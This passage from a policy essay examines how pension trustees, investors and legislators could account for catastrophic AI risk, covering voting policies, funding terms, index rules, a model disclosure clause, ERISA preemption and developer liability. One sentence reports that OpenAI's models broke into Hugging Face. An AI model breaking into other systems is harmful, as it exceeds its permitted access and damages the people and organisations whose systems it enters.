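At Anthropic, the trust and the founders choose the directors, so public shareholders cannot remove them. Public shareholders have more influence at Microsoft and Amazon, which own stakes in AI developers and rent them computing power. The board of either company could make its contracts with developers conditional on outside safety testing. Its directors would need to show that this served their own company's interests, and a developer might switch to another cloud provider if the condition were strict.

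Large American investors have given companies little reason to expect such votes. In its February 2026 brief, Majority Action reported that none of the 25 largest US asset managers or 25 largest US public pension funds explicitly mentioned AI in their voting policies. The group did not intend the brief as a comprehensive survey and does not explain how it ranked the investors or searched their policies. A fund can also vote on AI under a general policy about risk, so not mentioning AI does not prove that a fund is indifferent to it. But directors cannot tell from a general policy what would lead the fund to vote against them.

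Two smaller funds had written AI into their policies. The San Francisco Employees' Retirement System expects boards to explain how they oversee AI. It may vote against directors after poor oversight has caused "material harm to shareholders", but it generally will not base its votes on AI without a serious incident. Vermont's pension commission also considers voting against directors after shareholders have been harmed, and it decides case by case.

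Both policies are easy to defend under trust law because they depend on financial harm to a company the fund owns. For the same reason, they would do little to prevent a catastrophe. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, the incident barely affected the value of any listed company, so a similar break-in at a listed developer would probably not trigger a vote in San Francisco. The fund would act only after an accident had cost shareholders money, and the first such accident might be very large.

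Railpen, which runs the British railway workers' pension schemes, treats AI as a risk to society and the wider economy. It will consider voting against a director where it finds "egregious social impact" together with inadequate governance. This policy covers harm that never affects the company's share price. Such a vote would still come after the harm, but Railpen will also consider supporting shareholder resolutions on AI before anything has gone wrong.

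Funds that hire outside managers can also dismiss a manager who votes badly. In November 2025 Lander urged three of the city's funds to end a $42 billion index mandate with BlackRock because BlackRock had retreated from its climate commitments, according to *NYC Comptroller on corporate stewardship escalation, Israel bonds re-entry* (2026). BlackRock accused him of politicizing public pension money. Losing a mandate that large would matter to any manager, but the replacement may have no policy on AI either.

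Some asset managers may soon leave decisions about shareholder votes to AI. JPMorgan and Wells Fargo have replaced the firms that advised them on how to vote with internal AI systems. Majority Action worries that systems trained mainly on traditional financial measures and past votes would have difficulty weighing risks to the whole economy.

### Terms in private funding rounds

Private investors can negotiate contract terms, which gives them more power than public shareholders get from one vote per share. Venture investors commonly obtain regular financial reports, a veto over changes to their own shares and sometimes a board seat. They could also negotiate for prompt notice of serious safety incidents, access for outside evaluators, or a requirement that an independent committee consent before the developer weakens its safety policy. These rights usually end when the company goes public,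 unless the company writes them into its charter.

Investors have used funding terms to loosen the limits on a developer. When the Japanese investment group SoftBank led a funding round of up to $40 billion for OpenAI in 2025, the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. No investor in a frontier developer appears to have announced a comparable safety condition.

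Competition among investors makes such a condition hard to win. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May at a valuation of $965 billion, with Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia among the lead investors, according to Fortune (2026). An investor offering $500 million would have supplied less than 1% of that, and Anthropic could easily have replaced that investor. A lead investor would have had a better chance of winning the condition, especially if the others did not want to proceed without it.

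A large pension fund that invests through a venture firm can ask for a side letter, a separate agreement that gives one investor extra rights. The letter might require the firm to report safety incidents or let the pension fund stay out of particular deals. Trustees could justify this as ordinary protection for a risky investment, but they would have to negotiate it before committing the money.

### Refusing to buy

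A fund that chooses its own stocks can decline to invest in an AI developer if its trustees conclude that the return does not justify the risk. Bloomberg reported that SpaceX's governance deterred one Danish fund.

An index fund has no such choice. Levine considered excluding SpaceX but told Bloomberg that it "would be unprecedented for us and it is not simple". The city's funds had previously excluded only whole sectors. They sold their thermal coal holdings in 2016 and voted in 2021 to drop companies with fossil-fuel reserves. The NYC Comptroller's *Net Zero Implementation Plan Update and Recommendations* calls both steps consistent with fiduciary duty. Excluding Anthropic alone would cost much less than excluding every frontier developer, but trustees would have to explain why they still owned rivals that had disclosed less about the dangers they pose.

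Investors can instead try to change the index. In June, Levine and officials from New York State, Maryland and Illinois used the NYC Comptroller's *Letter to the London Stock Exchange Group and FTSE Russell Re* (2026) to question a Russell rule that lets large new companies into its American indexes early. Their funds managed more than $600 billion. If new companies had to wait longer, trustees would have time to see how they behave, and their share prices would have time to settle, before index funds had to buy.

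Index rules have constrained founders before. In 2017, after the social media company Snap listed non-voting shares, S&P stopped admitting companies with multiple share classes to the S&P 500. It dropped the ban in 2023. Index providers earn fees from funds that want to match the market, and an index that leaves out some of the largest new companies is less useful to those funds.

### Selling

A trustee may sell shares for financial reasons, but one fund's sale puts little pressure on a developer because it only changes who owns the shares. If enough investors sold, the share price would fall, so raising money by issuing shares would cost the developer more and employees' stock would be less attractive. But investors who did not share the sellers' concern could then buy at a discount.

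Selling also ends whatever influence the fund had. Levine said after the SpaceX dispute that he would rather push for better governance from within, and an index investor has few alternatives. New York's $7 million stake in Anthropic amounted to about 84,000 shares at the offering price, less than 0.01% of the shares the company sold in November.

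## What new law would make weighing catastrophic AI risk compulsory?

New York City's comptroller chose to ask Anthropic for caution, and his successor may not. Legislators and officials could require some attention to catastrophic AI risk in five ways, ranging from only advising pension trustees to making AI developers pay for the harm they risk, regardless of who owns their shares.

| Route | Who could enact it | Who could sue | Remedy | What could defeat it |
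|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance that AI risk can be financially material | The Labor Department; British ministers or regulators | Nobody directly, though members could cite it | None of its own | The next government withdraws it |
| A duty on large funds to study the risk | Congress or Parliament; a state for its own funds | Members and the regulator | An order to do the work, or a fine | ERISA, if a state applies it to private plans |
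| A rule on counting harm to the wider economy | Congress or Parliament; a state for its own funds | Members who want more caution, and members who want less | An injunction, removal of trustees, repayment of proven losses | *Dudenhoeffer*, if an agency acts alone; state constitutions |
| A required charter for frontier developers | Congress, or the state where the company is incorporated | Shareholders, unless the law adds a public official | A court order to the board | A move to another state |
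| Liability or compulsory insurance | Any state, or Congress | People the company injures | Damages | Federal override; bankruptcy |

### Guidance for trustees

Officials can issue guidance quickly because it needs no vote, and Britain has already issued some. The Pensions Regulator expects trustees to measure their direct and indirect exposure to AI, test the portfolio under "severe but plausible" market conditions, and check whether diversification would still help if all their investments fell together, according to Actuarial Post's *TPR guidance on “hidden” AI risks in pension portfolios*. The guidance is about market slumps, however, so a fund could follow it fully by modeling a fall in Nvidia's shares without considering a catastrophe such as an engineered virus.

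The British ministers' draft guidance from November comes closer because it names technological developments as a possible financial risk. According to Conway, it also stresses that trustees should challenge their advisers and document their reasons.

A member can sue trustees for imprudence and use guidance as evidence of what a careful trustee would have known, but she cannot sue them merely for ignoring it. Guidance would help the nurse whose trustees never discussed AI, because they could no longer say that nobody expected them to.

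Guidance lasts only as long as officials support it. In March 2022 the US Labor Department told fiduciaries to use "extreme care" before adding cryptocurrency to a 401(k) menu, and in May 2025 it withdrew the warning. The department could withdraw a warning about AI just as easily, and its current leadership is unlikely to issue one. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis, in April 2026 the department told its investigators to pursue breaches of loyalty, including conduct meant to advance ESG goals, and generally not to second-guess decisions that fiduciaries reached through a proper process.

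### A duty to study the risk

A process duty would require trustees to examine the risk but leave the investment decision to them, as Britain's climate regulations do. The law firm Travers Smith thought that approach was consistent with trustees' existing duties.

In the United States, the Labor Department's proposed safe harbor for choosing 401(k) funds also describes a process, with six factors for fiduciaries to consider, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Labor’s Proposed Regulation on Fiduciary Duties*. A safe harbor protects fiduciaries who follow the process, but those who don't can still defend their choice in some other way. A duty would penalize anyone who skipped the process.

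A model clause for AI could be as short as this:

> (1) At least once every three years, the trustees of a pension fund with more than $5 billion in assets must (a) estimate how much of the fund depends on frontier AI companies and their main suppliers; (b) consider, with suitable advice, how catastrophic AI risk could affect the fund's ability to pay benefits; and (c) record what they decided and why, and give a copy to any member who asks. (2) "Catastrophic AI risk" means the chance that an AI system causes, or substantially helps someone to cause, more than 10,000 deaths, more than $100 billion of damage or a permanent loss of human control. (3) This section does not require trustees to buy, keep, sell or vote any investment. (4) The regulator may order trustees who breach this section to comply, and may fine them.

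The $5 billion threshold is somewhat lower than the £5 billion that Britain used for its first climate reports. The definition in the second paragraph sets much higher figures than California's SB 53 does because an accident that kills 51 people would barely affect a large fund. Members can ask for the record because they otherwise have no good way to learn what their trustees discussed.

Suppose a fund manages $20 billion and has 12% of it in AI companies and their suppliers. Its trustees pay $200,000, or 0.001% of the fund's assets, for a study. The study estimates that a severe AI disaster would halve the value of the AI shares and take 15% off everything else, for a total loss of 19.2%. Moving half of the AI money into other companies beforehand would reduce the loss to 17.1%. The study puts the chance of such a disaster at 0.5% a year, so the move would save an expected $2.1 million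 a year. But the trustees expect AI shares to return one percentage point more than the alternatives, so the move would cost the fund $12 million a year. They record this reasoning and keep the shares.

The second fund has only 5% of its money in AI companies because its stock picker happens to prefer banks, and its trustees have never discussed catastrophic AI risk. In the same disaster it would lose about 16.8%, less than the first fund.

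Only the second fund is in breach, because it did not estimate, consider or record anything. The first fund did all three, and the third paragraph of the clause protects its decision to keep the shares. The second fund's safer portfolio is no defense, because its trustees arrived at it by accident and might abandon it the same way.

The regulator could order the second fund to do the work even though no member has lost money. Under existing law, a member normally has to show a loss. In March 2026, for example, a member of a commercial real estate firm's 401(k) plan sued the plan's fiduciaries for keeping a fund that allegedly ignored climate risk. Morgan Lewis reports that the member alleges the fund had excessive risk, weaker performance and higher fees.

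In Britain, ministers could not simply add AI to the climate regulations, because the power Parliament gave them in 2021 covers only climate change. In the United States, Congress could add the clause to ERISA. The Labor Department might try to impose the same requirement by regulation, but a court would decide for itself whether ERISA's duty of prudence supports the rule, and a hostile Congress and president could cancel it.

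### Why a state can't impose it on private plans

A state legislature could apply the model clause to its own teachers' and police pension funds, but not to the nurse's hospital plan. Congress wanted employers with workers in several states to follow one set of rules, so ERISA overrides, or preempts, "any and all State laws" that relate to a private employee benefit plan. Courts read "relate to" broadly. A state law is invalid if it refers to ERISA plans or has a strong enough connection with them, for example by changing how fiduciaries run them, and the model clause would do both.

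*SIFMA v. Ashcroft* (2024) shows how far preemption can go. In July 2023 the office of Missouri's secretary of state, John Ashcroft, who opposed ESG investing, began requiring brokers and investment advisers to get a customer's signature before letting a "social objective" or other "nonfinancial objective" influence their advice. The customer had to acknowledge, in wording the state supplied, that the resulting investments would not focus solely on maximizing financial return. Offenders could lose their registration or pay up to $25,000 per violation, and a willful violation was a crime. One firm, Edward Jones, collected more than 1,200 signed forms.

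The Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (SIFMA), a trade group for brokers and asset managers, sued. In August 2024 Judge Stephen Bough struck down the rules on four separate grounds, set out in the US District Court for the Western District of Missouri's *Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* (2024):

- A 1996 federal securities law bars states from making brokers keep records that federal law does not require, and limits what states can demand of federally registered advisers.
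- ERISA preempted the rules because they restricted which investments plan fiduciaries could recommend and gave those fiduciaries extra paperwork.
- The script violated the First Amendment by compelling speech that was misleading and politically controversial.
- The definition of "nonfinancial objective" was unconstitutionally vague. It could have covered an adviser who recommended a cautious portfolio to a cautious client, because such a portfolio does not maximize return.

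Missouri appealed, then withdrew the appeal and paid $500,000 of SIFMA's legal fees, according to SIFMA's *Court Enters Final Judgment in Case Striking Down Missouri Consent Rules* (2024). So no higher court has reviewed the district court's reasoning, and judges elsewhere may disagree with it. Lawyers at Cleary Gottlieb nevertheless expected similar state rules to face the same challenges (Lee, Gerber and Gariboldi, *District Court Holds Missouri's "Anti-ESG" Rules are Preempted by Federal Law*, 2024).

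Missouri wanted less social investing, but the ruling would also obstruct a state that wanted more caution about AI. Suppose California made brokers get anyone buying AI shares to sign a statement that the companies might endanger humanity. The signed statement would be a new record, and it would contain a claim that experts dispute. A state would have a better chance of defending a rule that required only a figure, such as the percentage of a fund invested in AI developers, because judges are more lenient toward compelled disclosures that are factual and uncontroversial. The federal ban on extra records could still defeat that rule.

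The ERISA ground for Bough's ruling may weaken. He relied partly on a Labor Department regulation that let fiduciaries consider nonfinancial goals in some circumstances, a freedom that Missouri's rules restricted. The department's November proposal would remove the tiebreaker, the clearest example of those circumstances. The objection to extra paperwork would remain.

### States that push the other way

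ERISA does not cover state and local government plans, so states can instruct their own funds. Several have used this freedom, and their wider power over contracts and business, to discourage social investing.

Texas's S.B. 13 requires the state comptroller to list financial companies that "boycott energy companies" and generally stops public bodies from investing in or hiring them. A federal judge held in February 2026 that the law violated the First and Fourteenth Amendments. In May a federal appeals court let Texas enforce it during the appeal, reasoning that the law regulates investment decisions and state spending, not protected speech. Texas could use the same design to protect AI companies from boycotts, and other states could use it to send their business to fund managers who study AI risk.

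Oklahoma's version failed in April, as Morgan Lewis reports. The law required state bodies to drop financial companies that the treasurer had listed as boycotting energy companies. Listed companies managed more than 60% of the assets of the state employees' pension system, so leaving them would have cost retirees money. The Oklahoma Supreme Court held that the law interfered with the system's duty under the state constitution to serve its members alone. An Oklahoma law ordering the system to sell its AI shares would probably fail for the same reason. The model clause would be much easier to defend there, since it leaves investment decisions to the system and has it consider how a disaster would affect members' benefits.

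Other states have targeted proxy advisers, the firms that advise investors on how to vote their shares. Indiana, Kansas and Oklahoma require extra disclosures from advisers who recommend voting against company management. These laws would cover recommendations to support most AI safety proposals. In June 2026 judges stopped Indiana and Kansas from enforcing their laws against the firms that sued. Tennessee requires advisers and other fiduciaries who serve its public funds to rely on financial factors. They could still raise AI safety if they explained how it affected returns.

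### Counting harm outside the fund

A third kind of law would allow or require trustees to count harm to the wider economy. Suppose a vote to delay an AI model would cost a fund $10 million on its AI shares, but reduce expected losses by $2 million on its other investments and by $3 billion for everyone else. Under existing American law the trustees should vote no, because their members would be $8 million worse off. If the law let them count the $3 billion, they could vote yes. If it made them count every dollar of harm equally, they would have to vote yes, and the nurse and her fellow members would pay for a benefit that went mostly to strangers.

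The British amendment that ministers rejected in favor of guidance was permissive. According to mallowstreet, 34 MPs from several parties supported it, and it would have let trustees consider members' views and system-wide effects. Another proposal, *Proposed draft changes to the Occupational Pension Schemes (Investment) Regulations 2005* (2025), would have amended the investment regulations to clarify which factors trustees may consider. Its drafters thought this also required changing the Pensions Act 1995 and adding matching rules for workplace pensions that individuals hold in their own names.

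The US Labor Department could not make this change alone, because the Supreme Court has read "benefits" in ERISA to mean financial benefits. Congress could amend the definition. ERISA governs about 670,000 plans covering roughly 90 million workers and retirees, according to Ballotpedia (2026), so the change would reach more savers than any state law could. But the bill the House passed in January would do the opposite by writing a "pecuniary-only" standard into ERISA, according to PLANSPONSOR's *DOL's Replacement ESG Rule Reaches White House*.

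A compulsory version would also be hard to enforce. One member could sue because the trustees gave up too much money, and another because they gave up too little. The judge would have to decide how much a safer economy is worth to people outside the fund. A legislature could reduce the problem by limiting what trustees may sacrifice, for instance to 0.1% of assets a year. Gosling suggests a similar limit that would let a fund put up to 5% of its portfolio into investments that credibly reduce climate risk.

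Even rules that gave trustees wide latitude would not change the duties of the company's directors. After *McRitchie*, a Delaware board has no duty to protect the fund's other investments, so it could refuse the fund's request.

### A required charter for developers

Legislators could instead require every frontier developer to become a public benefit corporation or to adopt a charter that puts safety first. States have unequal power over this question because, under the internal affairs doctrine, the law of the state where a company is incorporated governs the relations among its directors, officers and shareholders, even if all of its staff work elsewhere.

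California has tried to get around the doctrine with a statute that applies parts of its company law to outside corporations that do most of their business in the state and have mostly Californian shareholders. In *VantagePoint v. Examen* (2005), an investor relied on that statute to claim a separate vote that would have let it block a merger. The Delaware Supreme Court refused to apply the statute because the company was incorporated in Delaware. Delaware's courts would also refuse to apply a California law dictating how Anthropic's or OpenAI's directors balance safety and profit.

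Delaware could write the rule itself, but a developer's board and shareholders could then vote to reincorporate in Nevada or Texas. In March 2025, after Tesla had reincorporated in Texas and other companies were considering leaving, Delaware's legislators made it easier for deals with controlling shareholders to survive lawsuits. Because the state responded this way, and because corporate fees and taxes supply a large part of its budget, it would be unlikely to impose a safety charter on some of the most valuable companies in the world.

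A company cannot escape federal law by reincorporating in another state. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required listed companies to have audit committees made up entirely of independent directors, and Congress could require independent safety committees at frontier developers in the same way. Senator Elizabeth Warren's Accountable Capitalism Act of 2018 would have gone much further, requiring companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to obtain a federal charter that obliged directors to consider workers, customers and communities as well as shareholders. The bill never came to a vote.

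The Securities and Exchange Commission probably could not act without Congress. In December 2024 a federal appeals court threw out a Nasdaq rule on disclosing the diversity of company boards, holding that the SEC had no authority to approve it because the rule was too far removed from the purposes of the securities laws.

Requiring public benefit corporation (PBC) status would add nothing at Anthropic and OpenAI, which already have it, but would matter more at Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX. But Alphabet could comply by converting only the subsidiary that builds its models. As the sole shareholder, Alphabet would then be the only party able to sue the subsidiary's directors for neglecting the public. A useful law would therefore have to let someone else sue. OpenAI's terms with two state attorneys general are a partial precedent, although the attorneys general got their powers from OpenAI's history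 as a charity.

### Making the developer pay

The fifth route leaves fiduciary duties unchanged and makes developers pay for the harm their models do. Directors who care only about shareholders then have a reason to prevent that harm, and trustees who care only about returns have a reason to ask about it.

States have their strongest legal authority over liability and insurance. They have always made the law on accidental injury, and Congress has largely left insurance to them. A developer can't avoid liability by reincorporating, because courts normally apply the law of the place where the harm or the conduct occurred, not the state where the company is incorporated. State legislators could make developers strictly liable, so that injured people would not have to prove carelessness, and could require developers to carry insurance to sell a model in the state.

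The difficulty is that the harm could exceed the company's value. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion can release a model now or wait for testers, which would cost $1.5 billion in profit. Releasing now carries a 1-in-500 chance of an accident that does $2 trillion of damage to other people, an expected harm of $4 billion. The company can lose no more than its $500 billion, so shareholders' expected loss from releasing is only $1 billion. A board guided by that figure would release the model, because waiting would cost shareholders more.

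Now suppose the law makes the company insure the first $500 billion of damage, and an insurer charges a fair price for the extra risk. The premium adds $1 billion, which raises the expected cost of releasing to $2 billion, so the same board waits.

No insurer would sell that much cover. The best-known compulsory scheme for catastrophes, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, makes the owners of American nuclear plants buy about $500 million of private insurance per site. If an accident costs more, every reactor's owner has to contribute, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. A $16 billion policy would add only $32 million to the developer's expected cost, and its board would still release the model. The shared pool may be the more useful idea for AI. Developers who had to pay for each other's accidents would have a reason to watch each other's safety and someone to complain to about a careless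 rival.

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has proposed a way to make companies pay for disasters too large to insure or survive. When an AI system causes a smaller accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the risk the developer took, so the company would pay while it still had money. Supreme Court decisions are an obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) the Court said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the actual loss, and in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) it held that juries may not use them to punish a company for harming people outside the case. Congress could authorize a federal penalty instead. It could also protect developers by canceling state liability.

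### Accountability to everyone

In 2019 the Council of Institutional Investors, which represents American pension funds and other large investors, objected to companies' promises to serve all their stakeholders, saying that accountability to everyone means accountability to no one. Lucian Bebchuk of Harvard Law School and Roberto Tallarita developed the argument in *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020). Directors who answer only to shareholders can be judged by a fairly clear test, but directors who may also cite the interests of workers, customers or humanity can defend almost any decision.

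Many American states have statutes that let directors consider people other than shareholders when they sell a company. Bebchuk, Tallarita and Kobi Kastiel studied more than 100 sales to private equity firms under those statutes. Directors had obtained good prices for shareholders, and often payments or jobs for executives, but very little for the employees, creditors and communities they were free to protect.

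This is a serious objection to a rule that lets trustees count harm to the whole economy. A trustee who sold AI shares could say she was preventing a disaster, and one who bought more could say she was speeding up cures for cancer. It is also a good objection to relying on PBC status alone. It has much less force against the model clause, because trustees would answer to the same members as before, and a member could check whether they had done three specific things. OpenAI's safety rule avoids the objection differently, by giving directors a single mission, though a very broad one.

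### Expertise, paperwork and politics

Few trustees know anything about machine learning, but they also know little about geology or drug trials, and advisers help their funds invest in mining and pharmaceutical companies. Some pension advisers have begun to cover AI safety. Hymans Robertson, a British consultancy, discussed the Hugging Face break-in as an investment question for pension schemes, according to Actuarial Post's *Recent AI developments*. But advisers have no loss data either, and a board without expertise cannot easily tell a good study from a bad one. AI policy lacks the standard scenarios with figures that climate policy had, and the regulator could help by publishing a few.

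Box-ticking is a more likely failure. A consultant could sell 100 funds the same ten-page report, and British experience with climate reports suggests that many trustees would file it and carry on as before. A regulator could use the words "suitable advice" in the model clause to reject the worst reports, and members who read the records could embarrass a few boards. Beyond that, a process duty probably improves trustees' knowledge of their holdings more than it changes how they manage them.

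Any requirement that depends on an agency is vulnerable to political reversal. When the US Labor Department issued its November proposal, Labor Secretary Keith Sonderling said fiduciaries should not "advance political or social agendas", as Almazora reports, and officials said they hoped to end the cycle of reversals. Two days later the shareholder advocacy group As You Sow published *Proposed Labor Department ERISA Rule Puts Politics Ahead of Workers’ Retirement Security* (2026). Each side accuses the other of putting politics first, so the next administration will probably start the rulemaking again.

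Gosling explains that conservatives see the theory as a "trojan horse" for progressive causes because its advocates have described climate change, gender diversity, inequality and AI alike as risks to the whole system. A clause about one defined danger would attract less of this suspicion than a general duty to consider "systemic risk". Concern about AI also crosses party lines more than concern about climate does. But if a legislature names AI, people will ask it to name pandemics, nuclear war or government debt too, and it will need a reason to refuse. The best available reason is that pension funds hold a large and growing share of their money in the companies that create the AI risk, which is not true of pandemics.

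### Would safety regulation do the job better?

The strongest criticism is that fiduciary law is the wrong tool. A safety regulator can test a model, order changes and apply the same rules to every developer, but a pension trustee can do none of this and has no influence over a company whose founder controls the votes. Walkate and Stewart write that institutional investors are "market-takers, not market-makers", with no democratic mandate to fix society's problems. Widening investors' duty would not give them the power, skills or budget to act.

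Most of this is right. A law requiring outside testing before release would reduce the danger more than any duty on trustees. But legislators can pass both, and the model clause would cost a $20 billion fund about as much every three years as one junior analyst. Trustees who had studied the risk might also become useful supporters of regulation. Walkate and Stewart think lobbying is what worried investors do best, and a fund can lobby more convincingly after it has estimated what it stands to lose.

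Their recommendations are compatible with the modest version. They want better scenario analysis of systemic risks, and say regulators can help by "encouraging or even requiring" investors to do it. They object to making investors responsible for fixing those risks.

National regulators' authority also ends at the border. Friedman proposed his compact in the Irish Examiner because he saw little prospect of a global agreement on AI while the United States and China compete for the leading technology. But a Norwegian or Canadian fund that owns shares in Alibaba or Tencent, which both develop AI models, can ask their boards the same safety questions it asks Alphabet's.

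This reach is limited. The Chinese government has far more influence over those boards than any foreign fund, and Huawei, another Chinese developer, has no outside shareholders. A foreign investor can ask for information and occasionally get it, but Alibaba's directors would have little reason to delay a model at a Norwegian pension fund's request.
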